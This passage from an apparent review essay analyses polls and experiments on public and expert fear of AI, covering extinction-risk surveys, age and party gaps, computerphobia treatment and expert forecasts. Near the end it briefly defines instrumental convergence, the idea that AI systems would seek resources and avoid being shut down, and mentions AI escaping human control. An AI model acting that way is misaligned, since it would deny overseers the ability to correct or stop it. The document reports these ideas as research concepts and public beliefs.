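| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
| Politico, September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% |
| Yahoo, October 2025 | Very or somewhat likely that AI will destroy humanity | 53% |
| ABC, October 2026 | High risk of human extinction | 33% |
| The Argument, May–June 2026 | Likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% |

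The polls differ mainly in how likely a person must think extinction is before giving the answer the pollster counts. Someone who puts the chance at 10 percent would probably tell Quinnipiac that she was concerned, might tell Politico's pollsters that the risk was moderate, and would tell The Argument's that extinction was unlikely.

The September and October polls agree much more closely if only the strongest answers count. In the Politico poll, 17 percent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity and another 20 percent saw a significant risk, a total of 37 percent. In Quinnipiac's, 38 percent were "very concerned". Both are close to ABC's 33 percent, so headline figures of 73 and 33 percent can reflect similar public opinion.

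Some answers may not reflect a considered opinion. In the Yahoo poll, 61 percent said it was likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, and 63 percent said it was likely that AI would become so intellectually advanced that humans couldn't control it. At least 24 percent must have called both likely, though the two statements are hard to reconcile. A habit of agreeing with whatever an interviewer reads out could produce this overlap, and may also have affected Lee's results in 1963.

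The Argument's poll also asked voters for their two most important issues, and only 6 percent chose AI. Twenty-five percent of voters thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two. These rounded figures imply that roughly 7 percent of the people who thought extinction likely put AI in their top two, compared with about 5 percent of everyone else. A phobia causes serious distress, and it would be odd for people that distressed about AI to rank it about the same as others do. Perhaps the people who think extinction likely expect it to be far off, think voting can't prevent it, or don't believe in it very firmly.

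Wording affects simpler questions too. About four in ten Americans take a negative view of AI's effect on society when a poll gives them a way to avoid choosing a side, compared with more than half when it doesn't. In the ABC poll, 57 percent called AI bad for society and 42 percent called it good, so almost everyone took a side. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 39 percent said AI was having a negative effect on society, 11 percent said it was having a positive one, and the other half were unsure or didn't answer, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough to prevent*. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 5,119 adults in February that offered "equally positive and negative" as an answer, and 40 percent expected a negative effect on society.

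### Do the worried form one group?

Earlier questionnaire studies found that people who feared one effect of AI usually feared others. Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026), in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, looked for distinct groups among 5,255 adults, using their answers to nine questions in Pew's August 2024 survey. Six questions measured concern about biased decisions, impersonation, misuse of personal information, inaccurate information, weaker human connection and job loss. The other three were about excitement, trust and regulation.

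Their method, latent class analysis, assumes that the population consists of a few hidden groups, each with its own probability of giving each answer. Within a group, the probability of a whole set of answers is the individual probabilities multiplied together. For a person picked at random, the probability is the sum over all the groups, weighted by their sizes:

P(answers) = Σₖ (size of group k) × Πⱼ (probability of answer j in group k)

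A computer searches for the sizes and probabilities that make the real answers most likely. Rafe and colleagues settled on four groups.

| Group | Share of adults | Most common answer about the six risks |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme Alarm | 29.1% | "Extremely concerned" |
| Concerned Pragmatists | 42.8% | "Very concerned" |
| Moderate Skeptics | 17.5% | "Somewhat concerned" |
| AI Ambivalent | 10.6% | None; the most excited about AI and the most trusting |

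Rafe and colleagues conclude that Americans do not lie along a single scale from low to high concern, but the first three groups look very much like three points on such a scale, because people in each tended to give the same answer about all six risks. In the most alarmed group, the probability of answering "extremely concerned" ranged from 0.74 for job loss to 0.94 for impersonation and misuse of personal information. None of the groups worried a lot about jobs and little about privacy, or the reverse. This suggests that worried people differ mostly in how worried they are.

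The choice of four groups was also partly a judgement. The statistical fit kept improving up to seven groups, the most that Rafe and colleagues tried, and they rejected five because one group would have contained only 1.5 percent of people. The method also assumes that answers to different questions are unrelated within each group, but 26 of the 36 pairs of questions violated this assumption. People who tick the same column all the way down the page would cause this, and would also make their concerns look more uniform than they are.

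The study gives a little support to the fearful-temperament version of the general-fear hypothesis. The same survey asked about speeding, drunk driving and four other dangers on local roads, and the group most alarmed about AI rated each of the six as more serious than the other groups did. But the differences were small. On a three-point scale, the most alarmed group averaged 0.16 to 0.26 points higher than the AI Ambivalent group, and the averages imply that group membership accounts for at most about 5 percent of the variance in any of the six ratings.

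The Moderate Skeptics were the most sceptical about AI as a driver, although they were much less worried about AI overall than the people most alarmed about it. This result runs against the idea of a general fear.

### Young people have become the pessimists

The age gap in concern about AI nearly disappeared between 2023 and 2026. In 2023, Pew found that 61 percent of people over 65 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 42 percent of adults under 30. By 2026 that 19-point gap had shrunk to four points, and Pew describes the two groups as level. Technophobia should make older people the most worried, but growing up without computers can't explain a gap that shrank this quickly, because people's childhoods didn't change.

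On most questions about AI's effects, younger adults are now more negative than older adults. In the ABC poll, 65 percent of adults under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 59 percent of people in their thirties and 53 percent of those aged 40 and over. Annenberg's summer survey found that 47 percent of adults under 30 expected AI to be bad for the country, compared with 30 percent of people over 65. Yet Gottfried and colleagues found that 57 percent of adults under 50 used ChatGPT, about twice the share among older adults.

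Not every poll shows this reversal. YouGov (2026) found at the end of May that 28 percent of adults under 45 thought AI was advancing at about the right pace, compared with 18 percent of older adults. CBS News found that views were not closely related to age. But the technophobia explanation requires older people to be clearly more worried, and no poll from 2026 shows a large gap in that direction.

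It is less clear why young people turned against AI, though their job prospects are the obvious explanation. Pew found that the share of under-30s who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61 to 73 percent in two years, at about the same time as their general concern about AI rose. CBS News found that people who expected AI to take jobs were more pessimistic about it in other ways, but this may only reflect a general pessimism that extends to jobs.

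Young workers aren't the most worried about their own jobs. Among people who work, Annenberg's spring figures imply that about a third of under-30s worried they could lose their job or some of their hours to AI, compared with almost half of those aged 30 to 49. Young people may worry more about jobs they don't have yet, which the question doesn't cover.

The age gap is also wider on subjects other than work:

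| Expect AI to have a negative effect on | 18–29 | 65 and over | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The environment | 67% | 35% | 32 points |
| Household utility costs | 53% | 25% | 28 points |
| Education | 51% | 29% | 22 points |
| The creative arts | 53% | 32% | 21 points |
| Jobs | 69% | 50% | 19 points |
| Privacy | 72% | 64% | 8 points |

Job prospects can therefore be only part of the explanation. Party differences are also too small to explain most of the age gap. Concern about the environment could suggest a political explanation, since Democrats were also far more likely than Republicans to expect environmental harm from AI (58 percent against 37). But in the ABC poll, 63 percent of Democrats and 47 percent of Republicans called AI bad for society, a gap of 16 points. Even if the under-30s contained 20 percentage points more Democrats than the over-40s, that would account for only about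 three of the 12 points between the two age groups.

### Party, trust and other countries

Republicans were more concerned about AI than Democrats in 2021, but by June 2025 the two were level, at 50 and 51 percent, according to Pew Research Center's *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026). By October 2026, Democrats were more concerned. About three quarters of them thought AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans, in the AP-NORC poll.

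Republicans were the party more concerned about AI under President Biden, and Democrats became so under President Trump. Changing trust in the government might explain this switch, since a fearful temperament or a dislike of machines is unlikely to move from one party to the other in a few years. Gottfried and colleagues found a matching switch in confidence, with Democrats now more doubtful than Republicans that the government can regulate AI well. Some voters may also be following their leaders, since Trump has dismissed warnings about AI as a "hoax".

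Distrust is common in both parties. In February 2026, 67 percent of Americans had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62 percent in 2024. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) reviewed 251 studies from around the world in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* and found that trust in institutions can stand in for confidence in AI itself. For example, a patient may trust diagnostic software because they trust the health service that uses it. They also found more support for AI that helps people do a job, as in medical diagnosis, than for AI that replaces human judgement or threatens civil liberties.

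Comparisons between countries are another way to test these explanations. *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in 2025, and that concern was lower in many of the 24 other countries Pew surveyed. Technophobia does not explain this difference well, because American students had one of the lowest rates of technophobia in Weil and Rosen's study of 23 countries in the 1990s, and few populations have had more contact with computers since.

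Low trust in government fits the American figure better, but so does economic outlook, because a country with many office workers has many jobs that AI could affect. National averages can't separate these two explanations, so researchers would need to compare people within each country to see whether those who distrust their government are more concerned about AI than others with similar job prospects.

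### Many worried people use AI

A phobia should also make people avoid AI. The table shows the percentage of Annenberg respondents in the summer of 2026 who expected AI to have a negative effect, grouped by how often they had used it in the past month.

| Expect a negative effect on | Never used it | Used it once to a few times | Used it many times or almost daily |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States as a whole | 54% | 40% | 29% |
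| Education | 49% | 42% | 31% |
| Children's safety online | 66% | 63% | 55% |
| Jobs | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| Privacy | 68% | 69% | 69% |

Non-users were almost twice as likely as heavy users to think AI would be bad for the country, as we would expect if pessimists avoided AI. The gap was larger than in the 2026 Chapman survey. But the figures imply that about 71 percent of the people who expected AI to be bad for the country had used it that month, and about a quarter were heavy users. Pessimism and non-use, each treated as a yes-or-no answer, were only weakly correlated, at about 0.16.

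The pattern was also less clear a few months earlier. In Annenberg's spring survey, 46 percent of non-users and 47 percent of light users expected AI to be bad for the country. Only heavy users differed noticeably, at 34 percent.

Heavy users of AI were no less worried than anyone else that it would eliminate jobs or expose personal information. They differed much more in the benefits they expected. In the spring survey, 72 percent of them thought AI would be good for medical research, compared with 31 percent of non-users. That optimism may be a cause or a result of using AI, but regular use does not seem to remove worries about jobs and privacy.

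National trends are weak evidence for the same conclusion. The share of Americans who use chatbots rose from 33 percent in 2024 to 49 percent in 2026, though the question changed slightly, while the share more concerned than excited about AI went from 51 to 52 percent. If using AI made people less afraid, concern might have been expected to fall, but only by a little. Even if every new user had become 25 percentage points less likely to be concerned, the full gap between non-users and heavy users on AI's effect on the country, the national figure would have dropped by only four points. A few months of bad news about AI could easily have offset that drop.

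## Experiments on what raises and lowers fear

In the polls, heavy users of AI were more optimistic about it than non-users, but polls can't show whether using AI changed anyone's mind. Researchers can test this with an experiment, in which they divide people into groups at random, treat the groups differently and compare them afterwards. Random division makes the groups similar on average in age, temperament and everything else, so the treatment probably caused any clear difference in worry.

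Few studies of people who feared computers or AI fully meet this standard. In many, researchers questioned the same people before and after a treatment but had no untreated group for comparison, so something other than the treatment may have caused any change in fear.

### Treating computerphobia

From 1985 to 1988, the US Department of Education funded Rosen and Weil's Computerphobia Reduction Program, which first treated students and later added teaching staff. Its methods included relaxation, gradual exposure to computers, and information about them. In gradual exposure, a nervous student might start by sitting near a computer that is switched off, and touch the keyboard only when sitting there no longer bothers him.

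Rosen, Sears and Weil (1993), in *Treating technophobia*, evaluated the programme with 162 students who started treatment while taking a course that required computer use. The five-week treatment had two individual versions and one group version, meant for different types of computerphobic. Afterwards the students were less anxious, had better attitudes to computers and thought less negatively while using them. The three versions worked equally well, either because the staff matched students to the right one or because the method mattered little.

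The improvement alone doesn't show that the treatment worked. People tend to seek help when they feel worst, so some would have improved anyway, and their courses were also giving these students practice with computers. Rosen and colleagues checked the effect of practice by comparing them with similar students taking ten-week courses that involved computers. The treated students changed more in five weeks than the others did in ten. But students chose whether to start treatment, and those who did may have changed more because they wanted to.

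The results are also weak evidence about the most frightened students, because those who dropped out of the programme were more anxious and more negative about computers than those who stayed or those who never started. Six months later, Rosen and colleagues examined 41 students, a quarter of those who had begun. These students had kept their gains and were using computers much more, and half would now consider a career involving computers.

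Rosen and colleagues report both a 50 percent reduction and an eightfold decrease in the dropout rate from the computer course. The two figures can't both describe the same rate, because an eightfold decrease is a reduction of 87.5 percent.

In *An evaluation of two clinically-derived treatments for technophobia*, Brosnan and Thorpe (2006) gave nine anxious people a single treatment session, left 21 others untreated and followed both groups for an academic year. Anxiety fell three times as much in the treated group as in the untreated group, which suggests that about a third of the treated group's improvement would have happened without treatment.

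By the end of the year, the nine treated people were no longer significantly more anxious as a group than 59 people who had not been anxious to begin with. But with so few treated people, the gap would have had to be at least about 0.7 standard deviations to count as significant, so some of them may still have been noticeably more anxious. In a separate ten-week programme, Brosnan and Thorpe gradually exposed eight anxious people to technology, and the participants' anxiety fell to about the level of eight non-anxious people.

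These studies are small, but they all show that treatment can reduce fear of using computers. Ordinary experience with computers seems to work less well. Rosen and Maguire concluded from their meta-analysis that it was not enough to eliminate computerphobia, whereas psychological techniques had treated it successfully.

That conclusion makes worried AI users weaker evidence against the general-fear hypothesis. If people could use computers for years and remain computerphobic, AI users' worry could also come from a general fear of computers.

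### Headlines about extinction

In most experiments on concern about AI, researchers have tried to raise it. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran the largest of these experiments, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They tested whether talk of human extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation.

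In three experiments in 2024, Hoes and Gilardi recruited 10,800 people online, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom. One group read five headlines and opening passages about existential risk, another read about immediate harms and a third read about AI's benefits. A control group read none. They had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in topic but not in style.

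The table shows how much the existential-risk headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause each kind of harm, compared with the control group.

| Experiment | Scale | Existential harms | Immediate harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, February 2024 | 1–5 | +0.28 | +0.18 |
| Third, June 2024 | 1–5 | +0.25 | +0.12 (may be chance) |
| Third, June 2024 | 1–10 | +0.31 (may be chance) | +0.14 (may be chance) |

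An effect of 0.25 would result if one reader in four moved up one step on the five-point scale. Three of the results may be due to chance because Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses. Without a correction, three or four of those would probably look significant by luck.

The experiments showed no consistent sign that reading about extinction distracts people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points out of ten lower, just short of statistical significance after correction. In the third, they rated it 0.11 points higher. Even after reading about extinction, people still thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this evidence is about individuals, and that talk of extinction could still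 draw funding or regulators' attention away from present harms.

Contrary to the distraction hypothesis, the general-fear hypothesis predicts that a story about extinction should also make people more worried about bias and job losses, because they have one underlying fear of AI. If people instead have separate beliefs about each harm, the story should affect only their beliefs about extinction.

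The results partly support both views. Hoes and Gilardi found that answers about existential and immediate risks formed separate factors, as the second view predicts. But in the first experiment, the extinction headlines also raised ratings of immediate harms, by about two thirds as much as they raised ratings of existential ones. In the third, they raised ratings of immediate harms by about half as much, though that increase may be due to chance.

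That overlap could have explanations other than fear. Someone who reads that AI might become powerful enough to escape human control could reasonably conclude that it is also powerful enough to take jobs or spread convincing lies. The capability question may also have conflated a harm's likelihood with its impact, a flaw that Hoes and Gilardi noticed after the first experiment. When they later asked about the two separately, the extinction headlines had no reliable effect on either rating for immediate harms.

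Each person took part only once, so the experiments can't show whether the effects lasted beyond the survey.

### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people went to a public event at Harvard University about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its co-author Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on why advanced AI could cause human extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes before the audience asked questions.

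*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports on 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event. They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 did not change them.

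The people who knew least about the subject changed most. The table leaves out one person who had never heard the arguments before.

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

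Only two of the ten experts changed their estimates, so the fall in their average could easily be due to chance. The averages are also approximate because people chose from seven ranges instead of giving a number, so moving from "40–60%" to "60–80%" counted as a rise of 20 points.

Respondents also rated their agreement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Agreement rose from 93 to 96 percent, and strong agreement from 73 to 85 percent. Overall agreement had little room to rise because almost everyone agreed before Soares spoke.

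The event had no control group. To measure the effect of the arguments, the organisers could have randomly sent half the audience to a talk on another subject and given everyone the same two surveys. Without that comparison, we can't rule out that some people raised their estimates because they had just heard a speaker argue for a high number and could guess what the survey was meant to find. Anonymous answers reduce this pressure but don't remove it. The speaker and the moderator also ran the study, and both had a stake in the event going well.

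The audience was also unusual. Before the talk, 57 percent of the 89 respondents put the risk at 40 percent or higher. People who choose to attend a talk arguing that AI may kill everyone are probably more open to the idea than most, so the same talk might have persuaded fewer people in a more typical audience. About half the audience did not complete both surveys, and the results would omit anyone who left early in irritation.

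Kestin and Soares interpret the changes as people updating their beliefs, partly because those who changed their estimates also tended to become more confident. But the correlation was only 0.29, and a persuasive speaker can make people more confident even when he is wrong.

Newcomers and better-informed people started with similar estimates, but the newcomers finished higher. If the newcomers had simply learned what the others already knew, we would expect them to have started lower and caught up. Perhaps they had heard fewer objections to Soares's case, or perhaps only newcomers who were already worried came to the event. People rated their earlier familiarity only after the talk, so hearing how much there was to know may also have affected which group they put themselves in.

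### News stories, films and humanlike language

A longer text can also change people's opinions on some subjects, but not all. For *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), Hou, Hao and colleagues had 97 American adults read extracts from three articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards, they took a more negative view of AI's effect on society and had less confidence that testing could make AI safe.

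Hou and colleagues measured the strength of this evidence with Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The responses about AI's effect on society were about 147,000 times more likely if opinions had changed than if they had not. For safety testing, the factor was 37 in favor of change. For a set of questions about AI replacing human workers, it was seven in favor of no change. The result for fear of losing control of AI was inconclusive, even though the articles were about catastrophe.

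A general fear should also have affected the answers about work, and it apparently did not. This is an imperfect test because those questions were about whether AI would match doctors and teachers and whether people would prefer it to them, not whether they feared losing their jobs. Hou and colleagues also compared the 97 readers' answers only with the same readers' earlier answers. The safety-testing questions differed before and after the reading, so some of the change in those answers may have come from the questions.

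In the main part of the experiment, which was properly controlled, the other 718 participants read neutral articles about chatbots or recommendation systems. Hou and colleagues randomly assigned each participant a version that described these systems as if they were human or one that didn't. For example, one version referred to how AI models "think", and the other to the mechanisms behind them. The wording made little or no difference to almost all of the opinions measured, including fear of losing control. Lee found in 1963 that the idea of a thinking machine made people uneasy, but humanlike wording alone doesn't seem to be enough to produce that unease, at least after one reading.

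Frightening pictures don't seem to be enough to turn people against AI. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and Paintsil, 2021) tested the effects of words and images in a nationally representative online survey. People who read a description of AI as social progress supported it more than those who read one comparing it to Pandora's box. Some participants also saw pictures of virtual assistants, personal robots or menacing AIs from films, while others saw no pictures. The pictures had no effect on whether people wanted to develop, fund or ban AI.

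This result is limited evidence about fiction, because a still picture is much less absorbing than a film and many participants had probably already seen films about dangerous AI. It does fit the Chapman survey, in which people who watched more science fiction were barely more afraid of AI.

Less frightening messages about AI can be more effective. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Those about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, while those about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. Trippenbach and colleagues, who want the public to demand regulation of AI, recommend that campaigners talk about everyday harms.

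Trippenbach and colleagues explain the result partly by arguing that people avoid reminders of death. But people may also find extinction unlikely, or think they can do nothing about it, and the message test doesn't distinguish between these explanations. The result doesn't contradict Hoes and Gilardi, since a headline can make someone think extinction is more likely without making them want to do anything about it. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, seems to be an exception because it did affect public opinion. They attribute its effect to viewers' memories of the Second World War and knowledge of Hiroshima.

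### Does using AI make people less afraid of it?

Experiments have not clearly shown what raises or lowers fear of AI. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media* (2025), people used different AI tools during online discussions and gave their opinions of AI before and after. Compared with the control group, none of the four tools significantly changed answers to one of the questions. The average effects ranged from −0.13 to +0.23 points, and the largest could plausibly have been from zero to about half a point.

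The opinions in that experiment included whether AI-generated content is accurate and whether governments should regulate AI. Someone could trust AI-generated text a little more after using it for an hour and still be just as afraid of losing her job. One short discussion also differs greatly from the months of use that polls cover.

*Safety Nudges* (2026) describes a smaller but longer study, in which 45 people used chatbots for two weeks. For part of that time, warnings about AI's risks appeared during use. With the warnings, people less consistently judged the chatbot's answers to be correct, but their overall trust in chatbots did not change. Thirteen said their view of chatbots' trustworthiness was the same as before the study. People can evidently become more careful about a particular risk without turning against the technology, though a study of 45 people could easily miss a small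 change in trust.

A better experiment would recruit people who don't use AI, give a randomly chosen half regular access, and question everyone at the start and again several months later. It would measure nervousness about using AI separately from beliefs about jobs, hacking and loss of control. Results from treating computerphobia suggest that the nervousness might fall, but there is little reason to expect the beliefs to weaken too.

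### Does a change in fear show that it was unfounded?

Treatment for computerphobia and arguments about AI risk have different effects. The students Rosen and colleagues treated became calmer about using a computer, while the people who read the arguments in Hoes and Gilardi's study changed their view of what AI could do to the world.

Reducing a fear doesn't show that it was unfounded. Relaxation exercises would calm a nervous passenger on a badly maintained plane as well as on a safe one. But exposure to computers also provided evidence about the danger. A student who was afraid of breaking the machine or being unable to do the work learned from five weeks of successful practice that both were less likely than they had thought.

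Five weeks with a chatbot provide much less evidence about whether AI will cause mass unemployment or escape human control in ten years. They do show people what current AI can do, which may reassure some and alarm others. But a person can still expect those harms after five uneventful weeks without ignoring evidence the way someone would if they still thought a keyboard might electrocute them.

An experiment that raises people's fear of AI doesn't show that the fear is justified, because a false headline might alarm people as much as a true one. Researchers could test whether people respond to the reasons for a warning by giving one group a strong argument that AI is dangerous and another group a weak one. If both groups became equally worried, they would be responding to the conclusion rather than the reasons.

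## How experts' concerns compare with the public's

AI researchers are more hopeful about AI than the public, but they share several of its worries. In 2023, a large minority of them saw at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Their views help test the common explanation that people fear AI because they don't understand it. If that is right, the people who know most about AI should worry least.

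### How lay people and experts judge risk

Psychologists compared lay and expert views of technology long before anyone surveyed AI researchers. For *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked 76 people in Oregon to rate 30 activities and technologies, from skiing to nuclear power. Participants rated how risky each one was, along with qualities such as whether the people exposed had chosen the risk and could control it. This approach became known as the psychometric study of risk.

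In later studies with more hazards, the ratings grouped into two main factors. Hazards score high on "dread" if people feel unable to control them, if they could kill many people at once, or if the people who bear the risk don't get the benefits. They score high on "unknown" if they are new, hard to observe or slow to cause harm. Nuclear power scored high on both factors, and bicycles scored low on both. Lay people's judgements of risk followed dread most closely.

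In 1979, Slovic, Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein compared how three lay groups and 15 risk specialists rated the risk of 30 items. The specialists' ratings followed annual deaths more closely, with a correlation of 0.92, compared with 0.50 to 0.62 for the lay groups. One lay group ranked nuclear power as the riskiest item, while the specialists ranked it 20th.

Lay people rated nuclear power as very risky because they thought a rare accident could be a catastrophe. Ignorance of the death rates doesn't explain why they differed from the experts. When the researchers asked for estimates, lay people thought nuclear power killed fewer people in an ordinary year than anything else on the list.

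Slovic later argued that lay people were weighing important things that a death count leaves out. A mountaineer and a villager living below a dam might face the same chance of dying this year, but only the mountaineer chose the risk and can stop taking it. The contrast with experts is also less well supported than its fame suggests. Gene Rowe and George Wright pointed out in 2001 that few studies had tested it, and that these usually used small groups of experts who also differed from the lay groups in age, sex and education.

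AI probably scores high on both factors, since it is new, its worst possible effects are in the future, and most people have little say in how companies develop it. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, found that 55 percent of Americans and 57 percent of AI experts wanted more control over AI in their own lives, so this part of dread, a perceived lack of control, is not limited to the public.

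Slovic's specialists could use records of how many people die each year in cars or from smoking. AI experts know more than the public about how AI works, but they have to judge the dangers of AI that nobody has built yet, for which no such records exist.

### Where AI experts are more hopeful

McClain and colleagues' report for Pew is the most detailed comparison of experts and the public. Pew surveyed a probability sample of 5,410 US adults in August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts between August and October. It drew the experts from authors and presenters at 21 conferences, which covered ethics and policy as well as engineering.

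The experts were much more enthusiastic about AI than the public. Only 15 percent were more concerned than excited, compared with 51 percent of the public. The table shows the percentage who expected AI to have a positive effect over the next 20 years, from Pew Research Center's *Public and expert predictions for AI's next 20 years*.

| Expected a positive effect on | Experts | Public | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
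| How people do their jobs | 73% | 23% | 50 points |
| The economy | 69% | 21% | 48 points |
| Medical care | 84% | 44% | 40 points |
| School education | 61% | 24% | 37 points |
| Arts and entertainment | 48% | 20% | 28 points |
| News | 18% | 10% | 8 points |
| Elections | 11% | 9% | 2 points |

The gap almost disappears for elections. Among experts, 61 percent expected AI to harm elections, compared with 50 percent of the public. But 23 percent of the public were unsure, and about 65 percent of the public who had an opinion expected harm, so the experts weren't clearly more pessimistic. Still, knowing more about AI had evidently not reassured them. They were also about as worried as the public about people getting inaccurate information from AI (70 percent of experts and 66 percent of the public) and about biased decisions (55 percent of each group).

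The experts were less worried than the public about job losses overall but more pessimistic about some occupations. A quarter of the experts were highly concerned about job losses, compared with 56 percent of the public. Yet 62 percent of experts expected fewer jobs for truck drivers, while 33 percent of the public did. Experts were also more likely to expect fewer jobs for lawyers.

Twenty percent of experts thought AI would cause major harm to humans, compared with 35 percent of the public. This gives some support to the idea that public fear comes from misunderstanding AI, but the experts differed from the public in more than knowledge. Men are more optimistic about AI than women, and the published percentages imply that only about a quarter of the experts were women. However, this gender imbalance explains little of the gap. Among women, 36 percent of experts expected AI to be good for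 the country, compared with 12 percent of the public. Among men, the figures were 63 and 22 percent.

Experts may also be hopeful because they earn their living from AI. Among experts working at companies, 63 percent expected AI to be good for the country, compared with 55 percent of those at universities. Only 39 percent of company experts had little or no confidence in companies to use AI responsibly, compared with 60 percent of university experts. But university experts were still more than three times as likely as the public to expect AI to be good for the country, so either a company salary is not the main reason for experts' optimism, or a university career in AI has a similar effect.

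### The same forecast can lead to different levels of caution

People who make similar forecasts about AI can still disagree about whether to build it. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults about when AI might be able to feel and perceive. The median researcher estimated a 25 percent chance by 2034, and the median member of the public estimated 30 percent. Across all the forecasts combined, the two groups did not differ significantly.

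The public and AI researchers disagreed much more about what developers should do than about what they expected to happen. Of the public, 41 percent thought developers should never choose to build such systems, compared with 17 percent of researchers. The public was also more likely to think these systems would be more dangerous than other AI (59 percent against 46). Teaching the public what researchers expect would not remove this disagreement, because their expectations are already similar. It more likely comes from different values or different levels of trust in developers.

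### Practitioners who think AI is bad for society

Experts were much more pessimistic in a smaller, more recent comparison. Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, surveyed 76 people who research or develop AI and 212 members of the public, mostly in Europe, during 2025. About 46 percent of the practitioners thought AI's present effect on society was negative, and 51 percent expected its future effect to be negative. Among the public, the figures were 83 and 77 percent.

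Both groups ranked the areas that AI would help and harm in a similar order, and both were most negative about its effect on the reliability of information. These findings fit the Pew results, but the overall level of pessimism does not, since only 15 percent of Pew's experts expected AI to have a negative effect on the United States.

Recruitment probably explains some of that difference. Loakman and Lin recruited through university email lists, social media, industry contacts and a survey-swapping site, so people with strong opinions may have been more likely to respond. Pew also offered "equally positive and negative" as an answer, which 23 percent of its experts chose. With only 76 practitioners, Loakman and Lin's percentages could be off by about 11 points by chance, far too little to account for the gap.

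Loakman and Lin recommend that the public learn more about AI and that practitioners talk more to people outside the industry. But their survey gives little reason to think that information would close the gap between experts' and the public's views. About 30 percent of the public sample worked in technology outside AI, and their views did not differ significantly from those of the rest of the public sample.

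### How likely AI researchers think extinction is

The largest survey of AI researchers dates from late 2023, before many of the advances that have changed expectations. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. Most thought that AI that surpassed humans was more likely to lead to good outcomes than bad ones. But between 38 and 51 percent, depending on the question, put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 10 percent or more.

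Grace and colleagues gave each researcher one of three similar questions about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

| Cause and period | Median estimate | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, at any time | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI, at any time | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

The averages are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high estimates. The second row is also inconsistent with the first, because losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together. Different researchers answered the two questions, so no one necessarily contradicted themselves, but mentioning loss of control seems to have raised the estimates. Experts' answers depend on wording, much as the public's do.

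These results are hard to explain as technophobia. People who have spent years building AI systems are unlikely to be averse to technology, yet a large minority of them thought there was at least a one in ten chance of a catastrophe.

A later study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), asked about nearer and less extreme disasters. It surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025, using the Delphi method, which lets experts revise their answers after seeing how the group responded. The experts judged that 18 of the 24 risks they considered each had a more than 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if the world carried on as usual.

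The bar for a catastrophe was much lower than in Grace's result, though this finding sounds more alarming. Losses of more than $100 billion counted, and a single severe hurricane can cost that much. The estimates may also be too high. If the risks were independent, the estimates would imply a nearly 90 percent chance of at least one catastrophe within five years. The implied chance would be lower because the risks overlap, but people often overestimate small probabilities when they judge a long list of dangers one at a time.

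### Do experts who know more about AI safety worry more?

AI experts may know little about the arguments that AI could be dangerous. A researcher can improve image recognition without ever studying how an AI system might resist being switched off. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts which AI safety ideas they knew. Only 21 percent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would have similar reasons to acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

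The experts who were least concerned about catastrophe were also the least familiar with AI safety ideas. If concern came from ignorance, we would expect the opposite. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety, so their familiarity may result from their concern. The Harvard audience that Kestin and Soares surveyed showed no such pattern before the talk, perhaps because so many were already worried.

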